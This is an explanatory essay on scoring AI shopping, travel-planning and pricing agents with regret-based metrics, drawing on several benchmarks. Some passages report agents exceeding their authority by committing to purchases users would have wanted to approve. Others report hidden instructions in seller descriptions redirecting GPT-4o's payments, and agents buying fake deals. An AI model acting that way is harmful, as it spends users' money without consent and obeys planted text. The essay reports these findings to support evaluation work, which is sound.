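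No deal is the right result if every seller wants more than $700. The ceiling and floor are then both zero, so the share becomes 0/0. TERMS-Bench keeps such cases separate and counts how often a model makes a deal anyway. Of the 13 models, only Qwen3.6-Plus did, in 0.17% of cases. Other models may do so more often. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) found that a small model without negotiation training often treated agreement as valuable in itself.

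Whether a deal has failed isn't always obvious. In E-Commerce Bench, only 73 of 12,060 concluded negotiations with honest suppliers ended without agreement. But the models never finished 10.9% of all the negotiations they started, and the scores exclude these. Counting each as a zero would also be wrong, because an agent may sensibly stop replying to one seller after finding a cheaper one. Graders can avoid the problem by scoring the user's whole task instead of each conversation.

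### Bad deals and tiny stakes

A $720 purchase is $20 over the user's limit, so its share is −20/220 = −0.09. Fan and colleagues keep negative scores. In SocialReasoning-Bench, a deal above the buyer's limit counts as capturing no value. Under that rule, paying $720, paying $1,400 and buying nothing all score zero, so the score doesn't penalise overspending.

Negative scores penalise it, but one extreme result can dominate the average. The $1,400 purchase would score −3.18, enough to cancel out three perfect scores. Zhu and colleagues go further and assign minus infinity to any outcome that breaks a hard requirement. This makes the priority clear, but one such outcome makes the whole average minus infinity. Under any of these rules, the grader should separately report how often the agent broke a limit.

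Tasks with almost nothing at stake can also distort an average. Suppose the cheapest washing machine costs $699.50, so the most the user can gain is 50 cents, and the agent spends $5 on searching before buying it. The user has lost only $5, but that is ten times the amount at stake, so the score makes a small loss look disastrous.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) guards against this in its test of whether models ask users useful questions before answering. It divides each model's regret by the amount a reference strategy gains over answering immediately, or by a small fixed minimum if the gain is below that. With a minimum of $10, the agent that wasted $5 would score 0.5 instead of 10. The grader should choose the minimum before seeing any results, because the choice can change the ranking. Alternatively, the grader can add up the money across tasks before dividing,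 so that tiny tasks have little effect.

On Ta and colleagues' scale, a model scores 0 if it matches the reference strategy and 1 if it does no better than answering immediately. Apart from the safeguard, this is one minus the share of available surplus. GPT-4.1 had slightly less regret than Gemini 3.1 Pro before the division (0.337 against 0.340) but more after it (0.582 against 0.563). In product searches, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2.01 and Qwen 3.5 Flash 1.07, which means both did worse than the best immediate answer once the penalty for the conversation was included.

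### Ties and margins of error

If two shops share the lowest price of $480, buying from either gives zero regret. A grader that checks the purchase against a single reference solution would mark one of them wrong. A count of correct choices also handles near-ties badly, because it treats paying $481 the same as paying $640. *CrashGym* (2026) tests how agents choose interventions in simulated market crashes. It uses mean regret, which is low when an agent avoids costly mistakes. Ranks need a rule for ties, such as giving equal prices the same rank.

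The ceiling may be an estimate. CrashGym runs each available intervention eight times and uses the best average result as the ceiling. If two interventions are equally good, chance will usually make one look better over eight runs, and an agent that chose the other will appear to have some regret.

Other tasks have too many combinations for a solver to prove which is best. For these, *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a test of how agents gather information from people, gives a range for regret instead of a single number. If the best price found for a purchase is $480 and the solver can prove only that nothing costs less than $450, an agent that paid $560 has a regret between $80 and $110. With a $700 limit, its share is between 0.56 and 0.64.

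Averages over tasks need margins of error too. The overall scores for Opus and GLM-5.1 in TERMS-Bench differ by 0.008, but their 95% intervals extend about 0.015 on either side, so the order could be due to chance. Because every model faced the same 1,800 negotiations, the grader can run a better test by subtracting one model's score from the other's in each negotiation and checking whether the average difference is clearly above or below zero. Ahmed and colleagues put models in the same tier when statistical tests can't separate them, as with Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on profit.

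### Which scores to report

For a single purchase, the user needs to know the regret in money and whether the agent broke a limit. For a set of purchases, the grader should report total regret, the total amount at stake and the proportion of possible deals completed. Mean share is worth adding when tasks differ in size or use different units, as long as the grader states the ceiling and floor. Ranks are useful when the user can put options in order but can't say how much better one is than another.

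A pass mark suits a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a new version of an agent. The developer should set the mark before testing. Cumulative regret suits agents that can learn from repeated purchases. Worst-case regret is worth reporting when nobody knows the odds or when one large loss would be ruinous.

Even a well-chosen average can hide the risk of a large loss. One agent might lose $20 on every purchase, while another loses nothing on 49 purchases and $1,000 on the fiftieth. Both have an average regret of $20, but a user who can't afford a $1,000 mistake should choose the first.

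## Stating what the user wanted and finding the best option on the list

Most of the scores in the washing machine example need a ceiling, and the grader could set one because all four prices were known. The same method works for any closed catalogue, a list that stays the same throughout the test, because a program can check every entry and find the best one. Telling the program what the user wanted is usually harder.

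### From a request to a ranked list

Suppose the user no longer wants a specific model and instead asks for a quiet washing machine with a drum of at least 8 kg, delivered by Friday, for no more than $700. The catalogue has six machines.

| Machine | Drum | Delivery | Total price | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 kg | Thursday | $520 | 76 dB |
| B | 8 kg | Friday | $560 | 66 dB |
| C | 9 kg | Wednesday | $590 | 70 dB |
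| D | 7 kg | Thursday | $430 | 72 dB |
| E | 8 kg | Monday | $470 | 70 dB |
| F | 10 kg | Thursday | $740 | 64 dB |

The grader first turns each hard requirement into a filter that a machine either passes or fails. The drum size rules out D, the delivery date rules out E and the price limit rules out F. The feasible set is A, B and C.

"Quiet" can't be a filter because the user didn't give a maximum noise level. It belongs in the value function, which needs an exchange rate between noise and money. If the user would pay $5 for each decibel of quiet, the grader can compare the machines by adjusted cost:

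adjusted cost = price + $5 × (noise in dB − 66)

This comes to $560 for B, $570 for A and $610 for C. The grader should store all three totals in order. If the reference solution were just "B", the grader could record that an agent that bought A had missed the best machine, but not that the user lost only $10. The full list also shows any ties and gives the new best option if B sells out.

The $5 rate is probably a guess, but the grader can check whether a different rate would change which option is best. A is $40 cheaper than B and 10 dB louder, so B is better for anyone who would pay more than $4 per decibel of noise reduction. C is more expensive and louder than B, so it is never the best option, whatever the rate.

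Confusing a requirement with a preference can cause a larger error. Suppose the grader treats the delivery date as a requirement, but the user would have accepted Monday delivery to save $30. E's adjusted cost is then $470 + $20 + $30 = $520, and an agent that bought B has $40 of regret instead of none. A grader can also treat a requirement as a preference. If it only adds a $50 penalty for a small drum, D ranks first at $510, even though it can't do the user's washing.

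Filters also depend on what sellers write in their listings. *WebMall*, a test with four simulated shops and 4,421 product offers, includes tasks that ask for the cheapest suitable offer. As *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) explains, an agent has to identify the matching products before it compares their prices. The grader has to do the same. A strict filter will drop a cheap, suitable machine if its seller didn't mention the drum size.

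### When the user wants a whole basket

Checking every option is practical for six machines but not for a basket of ten products with 50 offers each. There are 50¹⁰, or about 98 quadrillion, possible baskets, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about three years.

If the products don't affect one another, the grader can take the best offer for each, which requires only 500 checks. This doesn't work when there are coupons, delivery charges or a shared budget. Suppose the user wants a washing machine and a dryer, and two shops sell both.

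| | Washing machine | Dryer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 | $480 | $450 | $930 |
| Shop 2 | $510 | $420 | $930, or $830 with a coupon for $100 off orders over $900 |

Buying each product where it is cheapest costs $900. Buying both from Shop 2 with the coupon costs $830, even though its washing machine is more expensive. Suppose Shop 2 also has a 10% code that can't be combined with the coupon. On this order, the code would save $93, compared with $100 from the coupon. If the user adds a $150 microwave, the order comes to $1,080 before discounts and the code saves $108, which makes it the better choice. The best basket and the best discount therefore depend on each other.

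The shopping tasks in *DeepPlanning* (2026) require an agent to build a cart using product details, sizes, shipping times, coupons and a budget. Some constraints apply to the whole cart.

For such tasks, the grader needs an optimisation solver, a program that can find the best combination without checking each one. The grader represents every offer j by a variable xⱼ, which is 1 if the user buys it and 0 otherwise, and every fixed-value coupon k by a similar variable yₖ. The solver then minimises the total cost:

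Σ pⱼxⱼ − Σ dₖyₖ

Here pⱼ is the price of offer j and dₖ is the value of coupon k. The constraints are that the user buys exactly one offer for each product, uses at most one coupon, and meets the minimum spend for any coupon used. Delivery charges and percentage discounts need extra variables.

The solver saves time by rejecting whole groups of baskets. Once it has found the $830 basket and shown that no basket with the $480 washing machine costs less than $900, it can ignore every basket containing that machine. Running the solver to the end proves that its answer is the best. If the grader stops it early, it still gives a limit on how much better the best basket could be than the one it has found.

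*ComboShoppingBench* (2026) first builds a hidden "witness basket", checks that it meets the constraints, and then creates the task from it. This guarantees that the task is possible, but the witness basket may not be the cheapest one that meets the constraints. If a grader treated its price as the best possible, an agent that found a cheaper basket could score above 1. In the benchmark's results, models struggled mainly with constraints that accumulated across products and with choosing between coupons that couldn't be combined.

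Graders also need to compare baskets by value, not just by contents. For DeepPlanning's shopping tasks, *HGM-Dual* (2026) reports how many of the correct products the agent selected and whether the whole cart matched exactly. In the example above, an exact-match score would fail both the $900 basket and the $930 basket from Shop 1, although they cost the user different amounts more than necessary ($70 and $100).

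### COMPASS and the best trip in the database

*COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) applied enumeration to travel planning. The researchers, from Apple and four US universities, first posted the study in October 2025 and later added models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced.

An agent plans a trip to one of 20 US national parks for a simulated user, played by GPT-5. Of the 281 tasks, 142 need only a hotel, 69 need a hotel and a flight, and 70 also need a park permit or tour. The database has more than 100,000 hotel offers and 67,000 flight offers. Each offer has its own identifier, so the grader can look up the exact offer the agent recommended.

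In 154 tasks, the user wants the best result on a single measure, such as the lowest price. In the other 127, the user wants as many items as possible from a wish list, which might include a gym or a direct flight.

The grader's program finds the best answer in four steps:

1. It turns flexible requests into specific options, so "any weekend in August" becomes a list of dates.
2. For each place and date, it searches the database for offers that pass the filters.
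3. It calculates the full cost, including how many rooms the group needs, and discards anything over budget.
4. It scores every remaining plan and keeps both the best one and the whole feasible set.

The filters make the search for the best option manageable. The database could produce more than 6.7 billion pairs of hotel and flight offers, but a sample trip from New York to Yosemite has only 1,800 feasible packages.

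Qin and colleagues mainly measure how often an agent's plan meets every hard requirement (the feasibility rate) and how often it also ranks in the top 5% or 10% of feasible plans (the optimality rate). The models generally produced feasible plans in 70–90% of tasks but reached the top ranks in only 20–60%, even though users had explicitly asked for the cheapest trip or the most features.

The agents weren't choosing blindly. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that the researchers ran five times, averaged as follows:

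| Result | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Feasible | 67.9% |
| Top 20% | 52.6% |
| Top 10% | 40.5% |
| Top 5% | 33.7% |

If no plans tied, an agent that picked at random from the feasible plans would choose one in the top 5% one time in 20. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in about half of the tasks for which it found a feasible plan. That is far better than chance, but still unreliable for someone who asked for the cheapest trip.

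### The trips agents never looked at

Qin and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to too little exploration. Errors in using the booking tools explain little of it for the stronger models, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 made errors in 0.5% of its calls and GPT-5 in about 1.5%. The small open model Qwen3-8B made errors in 12% of its calls.

The researchers measured exploration by search effort, the number of different valid tool calls an agent makes, and search yield, the number of different bookable offers it finds. The two can diverge because ten narrow searches may find fewer offers than one broad search. Stronger models scored higher on both, and agents that gathered more information succeeded more often.

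The researchers asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 for the cheapest five-day trip from New York to Yellowstone at any time in August 2025, which allows 27 starting dates. GPT-5 checked the calendar, concentrated on departures from Tuesday to Friday because it expected lower prices, and sampled dates across the month. Midweek trips were cheaper on average in the database. Claude Sonnet 4's exploration was thin. It tried only August 5 and August 12, gave no reason for choosing them, and recommended hotel dates that didn't match the flights.

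Letting agents write code helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the top 10% in 57% of tasks without code and 66% with it, a difference of about 25 tasks. The gain is much larger than the usual variation between runs, judging by Claude Sonnet 4, whose top-10% rate had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. A script can loop through all 27 starting dates and compare the totals, which is close to what the grader's program does.

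Searching more was not enough by itself. Without code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely made more than 30 different calls, and its success rate fell when it did. With code, it often searched that much and still did well. Qin and colleagues conclude that the model without code struggled to use a lot of information. Harder tasks may explain part of the drop, because an agent is likely to search longest when a good plan is hard to find. The comparison between models has a similar weakness because stronger models may both search more and reason better.

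Asking an agent to double-check its work didn't reliably help. GPT-5 reached the top 5% in 52.4% of tasks when users questioned its recommendation and 55.6% when they trusted it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the seven models did significantly better when questioned. The simulated users could object to a broken requirement, but the researchers told them not to comment on whether a plan was cheap or had enough features.

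### What counts as the top 5%

The same percentage cutoff can be much harder to meet in one task than in another. A sample hotel task in Death Valley has 51 feasible packages, so the top 5% contains two or three. The Yosemite task has 1,800, so the top 5% contains 90.

The price differences between packages may also be small. The cheapest Yosemite package costs $1,160.50 and the user's limit is $1,500, so the regret for any feasible package is at most $339.50. If prices were spread evenly over that range, the 90th package would cost only about $17 more than the cheapest. An agent that missed the top 5% by a few places would fail, even though its user would hardly notice the extra cost. Because the grader has the whole feasible set, it can report regret in dollars as well as rank.

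Ties are another problem with wish lists. One sample trip, to Arches National Park, has 19,589 feasible packages and seven wishes, and the best package meets five of them. Every package therefore scores from zero to five, so more than 3,000 packages must share the same score. The top 5% would be about 980 packages. If the cutoff falls inside a large tie, the grader's rule for ties determines whether equally good packages pass.

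A simple wish list may also misstate what the user cares about. In a sample business trip to Grand Teton, the eight wishes include a spa, a fridge in the room and a guest review score of at least 8.5. Each counts equally, so a fridge is worth as much as good reviews. The best hotel meets six wishes and costs $3,256.15. Price matters only if it exceeds the $5,500 budget, so a $5,400 hotel that meets six wishes would also have zero regret. A traveller whose company is paying might accept that, but most people paying for themselves would not.

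In the hotel-only tasks, an agent may recommend several options, and the grader scores the best one. This is lenient, since the user might choose one of the others. The database covers at most 20 hotels per park, so even a perfect score means only that the agent found the best plan using those hotels.

### Prices that leave something out

A grader can make a serious mistake with a simple goal like "lowest price". The first question is which price.

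*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) assessed 330 merchants by fixed rules and found that only about one in three published enough information for a ranked score. Even among those, the total including all charges was the term most often unclear.

Suppose one seller lists a machine at $480 plus an unknown delivery charge of up to $60, and another sells the same machine for $510 delivered. The lowest total is between $480 and $510. If the agent paid $560 delivered, its regret is between $50 and $80, and the grader should report that range. Assuming free delivery would overstate the regret if the charge were $40.

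Quantity causes similar confusion. The Tool-Lab experiment that Nordqvist describes tracked whether models chose the lowest unit price, including when the instruction was vague. Suppose a shop sells 250 g of coffee for $5 and 1 kg for $16. The larger packet is cheaper per kilogram, but it would cost someone who wants coffee for a weekend $11 more. Choosing the small packet is a mistake only if the user wanted the best value per kilogram. If the instruction is unclear about this, the grader has to ask the user or accept both choices.

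### Needs the user hasn't mentioned

In COMPASS, the simulated user is supposed to reveal every hard requirement during the conversation, whether or not the agent asks. In 4% of the responses they checked, human reviewers found that the user had not revealed information as instructed. This can make the grading unfair, because the grader may reject a hotel for lacking air conditioning when the user never told the agent they needed it.

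In a test by Visa (2026), the payments company, simulated shoppers held back some of their requirements, and agents had to discover them through conversation. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes a shopper who needed a TV with Dolby Vision, a 30-day return window and compatibility with a child's games console, but volunteered only some of this.

Visa ran each of 22 models three times through 15 scenarios involving TVs, laptops and hair appliances, for a total of 990 runs. To pass, an agent had to uncover every requirement and decide correctly whether to buy, which meant buying nothing if nothing suitable was available. Agents passed 57.2% of runs. The best two models, from Google and Meta, each passed 82.2%, and the worst passed 28.9%. A week later, 蘇 (2026), in *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*, reported an overall rate of 56.6%, citing Visa's announcement in Taiwan.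 That is about six fewer passes.

Passing Visa's test, like passing a completion check, doesn't show that the agent found the best option. An agent could pass by buying a $900 TV when a $700 one also met every requirement. To measure that loss, Visa would have to rank all the suitable products, as Qin and colleagues did with trips.

An agent can also fail after buying the right product, because Visa requires it to have enough information to justify its decision, which rules out lucky guesses. An agent that buys the perfect TV without asking about the games console fails, even though its regret is zero. This is a sensible way to test the agent's conduct, but it complicates one of Visa's more alarming results, that about 54% of failed runs (23% of all runs) ended in a purchase. Some of those purchases may have suited the shopper by luck.

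The five models that uncovered the most hidden requirements passed 70.2% of runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Part of this difference follows from the rules, since a run can pass only if the model uncovers every requirement. The comparison would be more informative if Visa also reported how often each group bought a suitable product.

Models were also inconsistent, passing all three attempts in only 34.2% of model-scenario pairs. If each model always passed or always failed a given scenario, that figure would match the overall pass rate of 57.2%. If every run had an independent 57.2% chance of passing, it would be about 19%. The actual figure lies between the two, so a single attempt is a poor guide to whether a model handles a scenario reliably.

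When a user has a need they didn't state, the fair baseline depends on whether the agent could have discovered it. Suppose the user had asked for an 8 kg machine without mentioning noise. A is the best choice on price alone, at $520, but B is better by $10 once noise is counted. If the user would have answered a question about noise, the agent's failure to ask left them $10 worse off. If the user realised that noise mattered only after the first wash, no question could have uncovered the preference, and the agent shouldn't be blamed for choosing A.

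*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) finds that whether an agent should buy something depends not only on how well it fits the user's preferences, but also on whether the agent has sufficient grounds to act, whether the purchase is reversible, how much it costs and how urgent it is. Models often committed to purchases that people would have wanted to approve first. The right threshold for acting without approval varied between people, and a few examples labelled by the person set it more accurately than any change of prompt or model tested. A grader could likewise ask the user to judge a few sample purchases before writing the value function.

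### A bargain that doesn't exist

The cheapest suitable listing may be a fake. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports on a test of nine AI models over 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. In 37% of those runs, the model bought a plainly fake deal. Only Claude Opus avoided doing so every time. If every model did the same number of runs, the other eight bought a fake deal about 42% of the time on average.

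A grader that considers only price can also mistake a fraudulent listing for the best option. Suppose someone adds a fake $150 listing to the original washing machine example, where the cheapest genuine offer is $480 and the machine is worth $700 to the user. The grader would calculate a surplus of $550 for the fake listing and use that as the ceiling.

| Purchase | Regret by listed price | What the user really gets | True regret |
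|---|---|---|---|
| Fake at $150 | $0 | Loses $150 | $370 |
| Genuine at $480 | $330 | Gains $220 | $0 |

The agent that was cheated gets a perfect score, while the one that made the best purchase appears to have wasted $330. A more powerful solver would find the fake faster but produce the same scores.

The value function should therefore include the chance that the product arrives. If that chance is q and the user gets no refund, the $150 listing is worth 700q − 150 on average. That exceeds the genuine offer's $220 only if q is above about 53%. With a guaranteed full refund, the threshold falls to 40%, before counting the trouble of claiming the refund. The chance that an obviously fake listing delivers is far below both thresholds, so the grader can exclude it from the feasible set.

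Some offers have a real price but a fake discount. For example, a shop may sell a machine for $560 and falsely claim that it used to cost $900. A grader that measures what the user pays will rank this offer correctly, but one that rewards the size of the discount will rank it too high.

The designer of a simulated shop knows which listings are fake, but a grader who collects prices from the web may include fake shops by mistake. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reports that scammers are using AI to create websites and online shops, and that AI tools are accidentally directing people to them. Checking every seller would take too long, but the grader only needs the best genuine offer to set the ceiling, so they can start at the top of the ranked list and stop at the first genuine seller.

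## Simulated markets in which the grader sees every price

Sellers in a market answer questions, make offers and change their prices, whereas a catalogue stays the same while an agent searches it. Researchers who simulate a market decide what each seller charges and has in stock, what its products cost to supply and how much each customer values them. The agent has to discover these facts by asking or by trial and error, but the grader can look them up and calculate what the agent could have achieved.

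### One meal, three restaurants

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulated market, developed mostly at Microsoft, where AI agents buy restaurant meals and building work from AI agents that represent the businesses. The buying agent searches for businesses, sends them questions, receives priced offers and pays for one. The study's models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

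The grader scores each purchase with a short formula:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every dish and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the dishes.

One sample customer wants a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, and has a target price of $10.99. If the average price is $11, the meal is worth $22 to her. Suppose three restaurants serve the dish.

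| Restaurant | Price | What is missing | Customer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8 | Live music | $0 − $8 = −$8 |
| B | $9 | Nothing | $22 − $9 = $13 |
| C | $12 | Nothing | $22 − $12 = $10 |

B is the best choice, so regret is $3 at C and $21 at A. The formula counts a cheap meal without music as an $8 loss, though a real customer would probably still enjoy the flautas.

As with the washing machine, the share of available value depends on how much the purchase is assumed to be worth. C's share is 10/13, or 77%, but it would be 91% if the researchers had set the value at four times the average price.

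### What each piece of information is worth

Bansal and colleagues compare the agents with four simple rules, which differ in what the buyer knows. Under all four, the buyer chooses only from restaurants that serve the dish.

| Rule | Knows prices | Knows amenities | Average utility in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | No | No | $5 |
| Pick the cheapest | Yes | No | −$8 |
| Pick at random among those with every amenity | No | Yes | $11.50 |
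| Pick the cheapest with every amenity (optimal) | Yes | Yes | $13 |

The differences show how much each piece of information is worth. In this example, learning about the amenities raises the average from $5 to $11.50, and learning the prices as well adds only $1.50. An agent that averages about $11.50 is probably checking amenities properly but not comparing prices.

Picking the cheapest restaurant does badly here only because A happens to lack live music. Over many customers it should beat picking at random, because the simulator draws prices independently of amenities, so a cheap restaurant is as likely as any other to have the right ones.

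The researchers also varied how agents found restaurants. With "perfect search", the agent received the three businesses that best matched the request. With "lexical search", it had to write its own query and look through pages of ten results matched on menu items. The gap between the two versions measures how much the agent loses to poor search, and the gap between perfect search and the optimum measures how much it loses afterwards, when it asks questions and chooses.

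With lexical search, models such as GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 beat both rules that ignore amenities. With perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum and beat the random choice among restaurants with every amenity. So most of the loss for these two models came from failing to find the right restaurants. The small open model Qwen3-14B did poorly with both kinds of search. It sometimes stopped before paying or made too many purchases, which better search results could not fix.

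### Longer lists and first offers

When the researchers raised the limit on agents' search results from three to 100, customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Microsoft's blog post *Magentic Marketplace* reports that the total for the 100 customers fell from about 1,800 to 600 with Sonnet 4. The optimum was about 2,200.

Worse offers can't explain the drop, because the same restaurants were in the market throughout and an agent with 100 results could have ignored all but the best three.

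Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its total still fell, from about 1,700 to 1,350. The extra conversations didn't help here, whereas in COMPASS, the travel-planning test, agents that gathered more information succeeded more often. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable restaurants, whose offers may then arrive first.

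Every model that reliably completed purchases strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60–100% of the time, while the second and third offers often got 0–7%. The rates in Microsoft's chart are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably rests on about 15 purchases. That is enough to show a strong preference for first offers, but not to rank the models by how strong it is.

The simple rules help show how much customers lose from this habit. If the three flautas offers arrive in random order, an agent that always accepts the first averages $5, the same as picking a restaurant at random. If it first checks the amenities and then accepts the first suitable offer, it averages $11.50. If all the offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing when the agent accepts the first. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, therefore checks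 for sensitivity to order before measuring a model's preferences.

A simulator also lets researchers keep the prices the same and change only what a business claims about itself. Bansal and colleagues added fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions to some descriptions, and compared the results with those from honest descriptions. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but with GPT-4o, hidden instructions could redirect every payment to the dishonest business.

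### When the user is the merchant

Selling agents can also settle too early. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), three buyers opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. An untrained agent pursued the buyer who bid $10.50 and had a budget of $25.40, and never approached another who could have paid up to $40.11. Only someone who knows the budgets can see this mistake. After training, the agent began by quoting the $34.99 list price to all three.

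Ahmed and colleagues calculate the best possible profit for every sale in Bazaar, the Visa Research simulation in which models compete with three automated merchants. The market has 24 customers and runs for about 80 rounds. In each round, the agent offers every customer a product and a price. The product has three features, each with five levels, which makes 125 possible versions. Each customer chooses the offer with the highest value minus price. The agent then learns which offer won and its price, but not the customer's tastes or the losing rivals' bids.

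To find the best possible profit, the grader starts with the rival offer the agent has to beat. Let q be the highest value minus price that any rival offers the customer. If the customer values version x at V(x), the agent can win with any price below V(x) − q. Subtracting the cost of supplying that version, c(x), gives the profit, and the oracle picks the version that makes it largest:

π* = max over x of [V(x) − q − c(x)], or zero if this is negative

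Because q is the same for every version, the oracle always offers the version with the largest gap between value and cost. The rivals affect only how much of that gap the oracle can keep.

For example, in Bazaar's cost and value tables, one type of customer likes all three features, and the agent's best bundle for them costs $83.50 to supply. The strongest rival offers a simpler product for $77.80, and the bundle is worth $19 more to the customer than that product. The agent can therefore charge up to $96.80, for a profit of $13.30.

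| The agent's offer | Result | Profit | Regret | Type of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best bundle at $94 | Wins | $10.50 | $2.80 | Underpricing |
| Best bundle at $98 | Loses | $0 | $13.30 | Lost sale |
| Plainer bundle at $86 (costs $79, worth $9 more than the rival's) | Wins | $7 | $6.30 | Underpricing |

Ahmed and colleagues split total regret into lost sales and underpricing. The name "underpricing" can be misleading, as in the last row. The customer there would have paid at most $86.80 for the plainer bundle, so the price was nearly right and the main mistake was the choice of product.

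### Less than a third of the possible profit

Ahmed and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them ten times. The table shows three of these models, one at two settings, and two standard learning rules that use no language model.

| Merchant | Profit | Auctions won | Profit per win | Regret from lost sales | Regret from underpricing | Share of oracle profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extra-high effort | $2,976 | 67.8% | $2.39 | $2,678 | $3,628 | 32.1% |
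| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2,614 | 77.9% | $1.83 | $1,565 | $4,264 | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | $1,936 | 76.0% | $1.38 | $1,570 | $5,058 | 22.5% |
| Thompson Sampling | $1,426 | 66.4% | $1.17 | – | – | – |
| EXP4 | $1,023 | 35.5% | $1.57 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning effort | $266 | 36.2% | $0.40 | $7,703 | $3,054 | 2.5% |

Even the best agent earned less than a third of what the oracle could have earned. But the oracle knows in advance every customer's tastes, when those tastes will change, and every rival's sealed bid. Between rounds 31 and 40, half the customers switch which features they prefer, without the merchants being told. No merchant could have adjusted before seeing evidence of the switch, so part of the gap was unavoidable.

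The learning rules are a fairer comparison because they receive no hidden information. Thompson Sampling, which dates from 1933, keeps a running estimate of how often each choice wins and tends to pick the choices that look best. It earned more than six of the 11 models did at their basic settings. However, both rules were told only whether they had won, not how much they had earned, so they could not learn that a $12 margin beats a $1 margin. A rule that learned from profits might have been harder to beat.

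Splitting the regret shows how extra reasoning helped GPT-5.4. At high effort, lost sales fell from 72% of its regret to 24%. Its regret from underpricing rose by about $2,000 because it won about twice as many auctions, but its underpricing per win fell from roughly $4.50 to $3.50.

Because the designers control what changes in the market, the grader can also check an agent's explanation of its losses. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 30 of its first 34 auctions for a customer, then lost all 35 held after that customer's tastes changed. It concluded that its rivals had lower costs, and it returned to its old product. This explanation was wrong, because costs had stayed the same and the customer now wanted something else.

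### When success lowers the ceiling

Rivals in Bazaar react to the agent. Each starts with a price $3 above cost, then cuts its margin by 25 to 75 cents whenever it loses a customer, down to a minimum of $1. When it wins a customer, it raises its margin by between 50 cents and $1.50.

Suppose the agent sells the best bundle in the earlier example for $94 every round. Its rivals keep losing, so they cut their prices from $77.80 to $75.80. The most the agent could charge drops from $96.80 to $94.80, and its best possible profit from $13.30 to $11.30. The agent still makes $10.50 per sale, but its score, which is its share of the best possible profit, rises from 79% to 93%.

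Weak agents have the opposite problem. Adding profit to regret gives a ceiling of about $11,000 for GPT-5.4 without reasoning effort, compared with $8,400 for Gemini. When a merchant keeps losing sales, its rivals can raise their prices, which makes each lost sale look more valuable. As a result, the two models differ by $2,348 in profit but by $4,928 in regret. GPT-5.4 couldn't have earned the $11,000, because its rivals would have cut their prices once it started winning.

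### Letting the rivals react to the alternative

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, identified this flaw in the standard definition of regret and proposed an alternative called policy regret. Let gₜ be the profit in round t, which can depend on every choice the agent has made so far. If the agent chose x₁, x₂ and so on, and the baseline is a single choice y repeated every round, then:

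standard regret = max over y of Σ [gₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y) − gₜ(x₁, …, xₜ)]

policy regret = max over y of Σ [gₜ(y, …, y) − gₜ(x₁, …, xₜ)]

Standard regret is calculated by assuming that rivals would respond to the baseline just as they responded to the agent, while policy regret accounts for how their responses would change.

Suppose a product costs a merchant $80, and the merchant can charge either $89 or $99 for it. The merchant's one rival starts at $100, drops to $90 after any round in which the merchant charges $89, and returns to $100 after any round in which the merchant charges $99. Customers buy from whoever is cheaper. A merchant that charges $89 for ten rounds earns $90.

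Standard regret is calculated using the prices the rival actually charged. Against those prices, a merchant charging $99 would have made $19 in the first round and then lost nine sales to the rival's $90 price, so charging $89 appears to be the best choice and regret is zero. But if the merchant had charged $99 from the start, the rival would have stayed at $100 and the merchant would have earned $190, so its policy regret is $100.

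An agent can score low on standard regret by making every alternative look bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) says that standard regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts.

Low policy regret is much harder to guarantee. Arora and colleagues prove that, for any learning algorithm, some opponent will make its policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their proof uses an opponent that never forgets the first move, like a supplier who permanently refuses discounts to anyone who opens with the wrong message. The agent has to choose its opening message before it knows anything about the supplier. If it chooses wrong, its standard regret would still be zero, because nothing it does afterwards makes any difference.

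Low policy regret is easier to achieve if opponents remember only a limited number of rounds. The agent can then repeat each choice for longer than the opponent's memory and learn from the average result, most of which will reflect the opponent's response to that choice. This slows learning. If a standard method's regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, T, its policy regret when used this way grows like T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 100 instead of 32 after 1,000 rounds. Bazaar's rivals don't quite meet the memory condition, because they carry their margins forward from one round to the next.

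Ahmed and colleagues cite policy regret to explain why Bazaar's ceiling moves, but their oracle still plays against the prices that rivals set in response to the real agent. Their recalculated ceiling, which put Opus 4.6 ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, uses the median rival offer across models in each round. This makes the comparison fairer, but the median offers don't change in response to the oracle either. An agent whose rivals charged unusually high prices in some round could even earn more than the recalculated ceiling.

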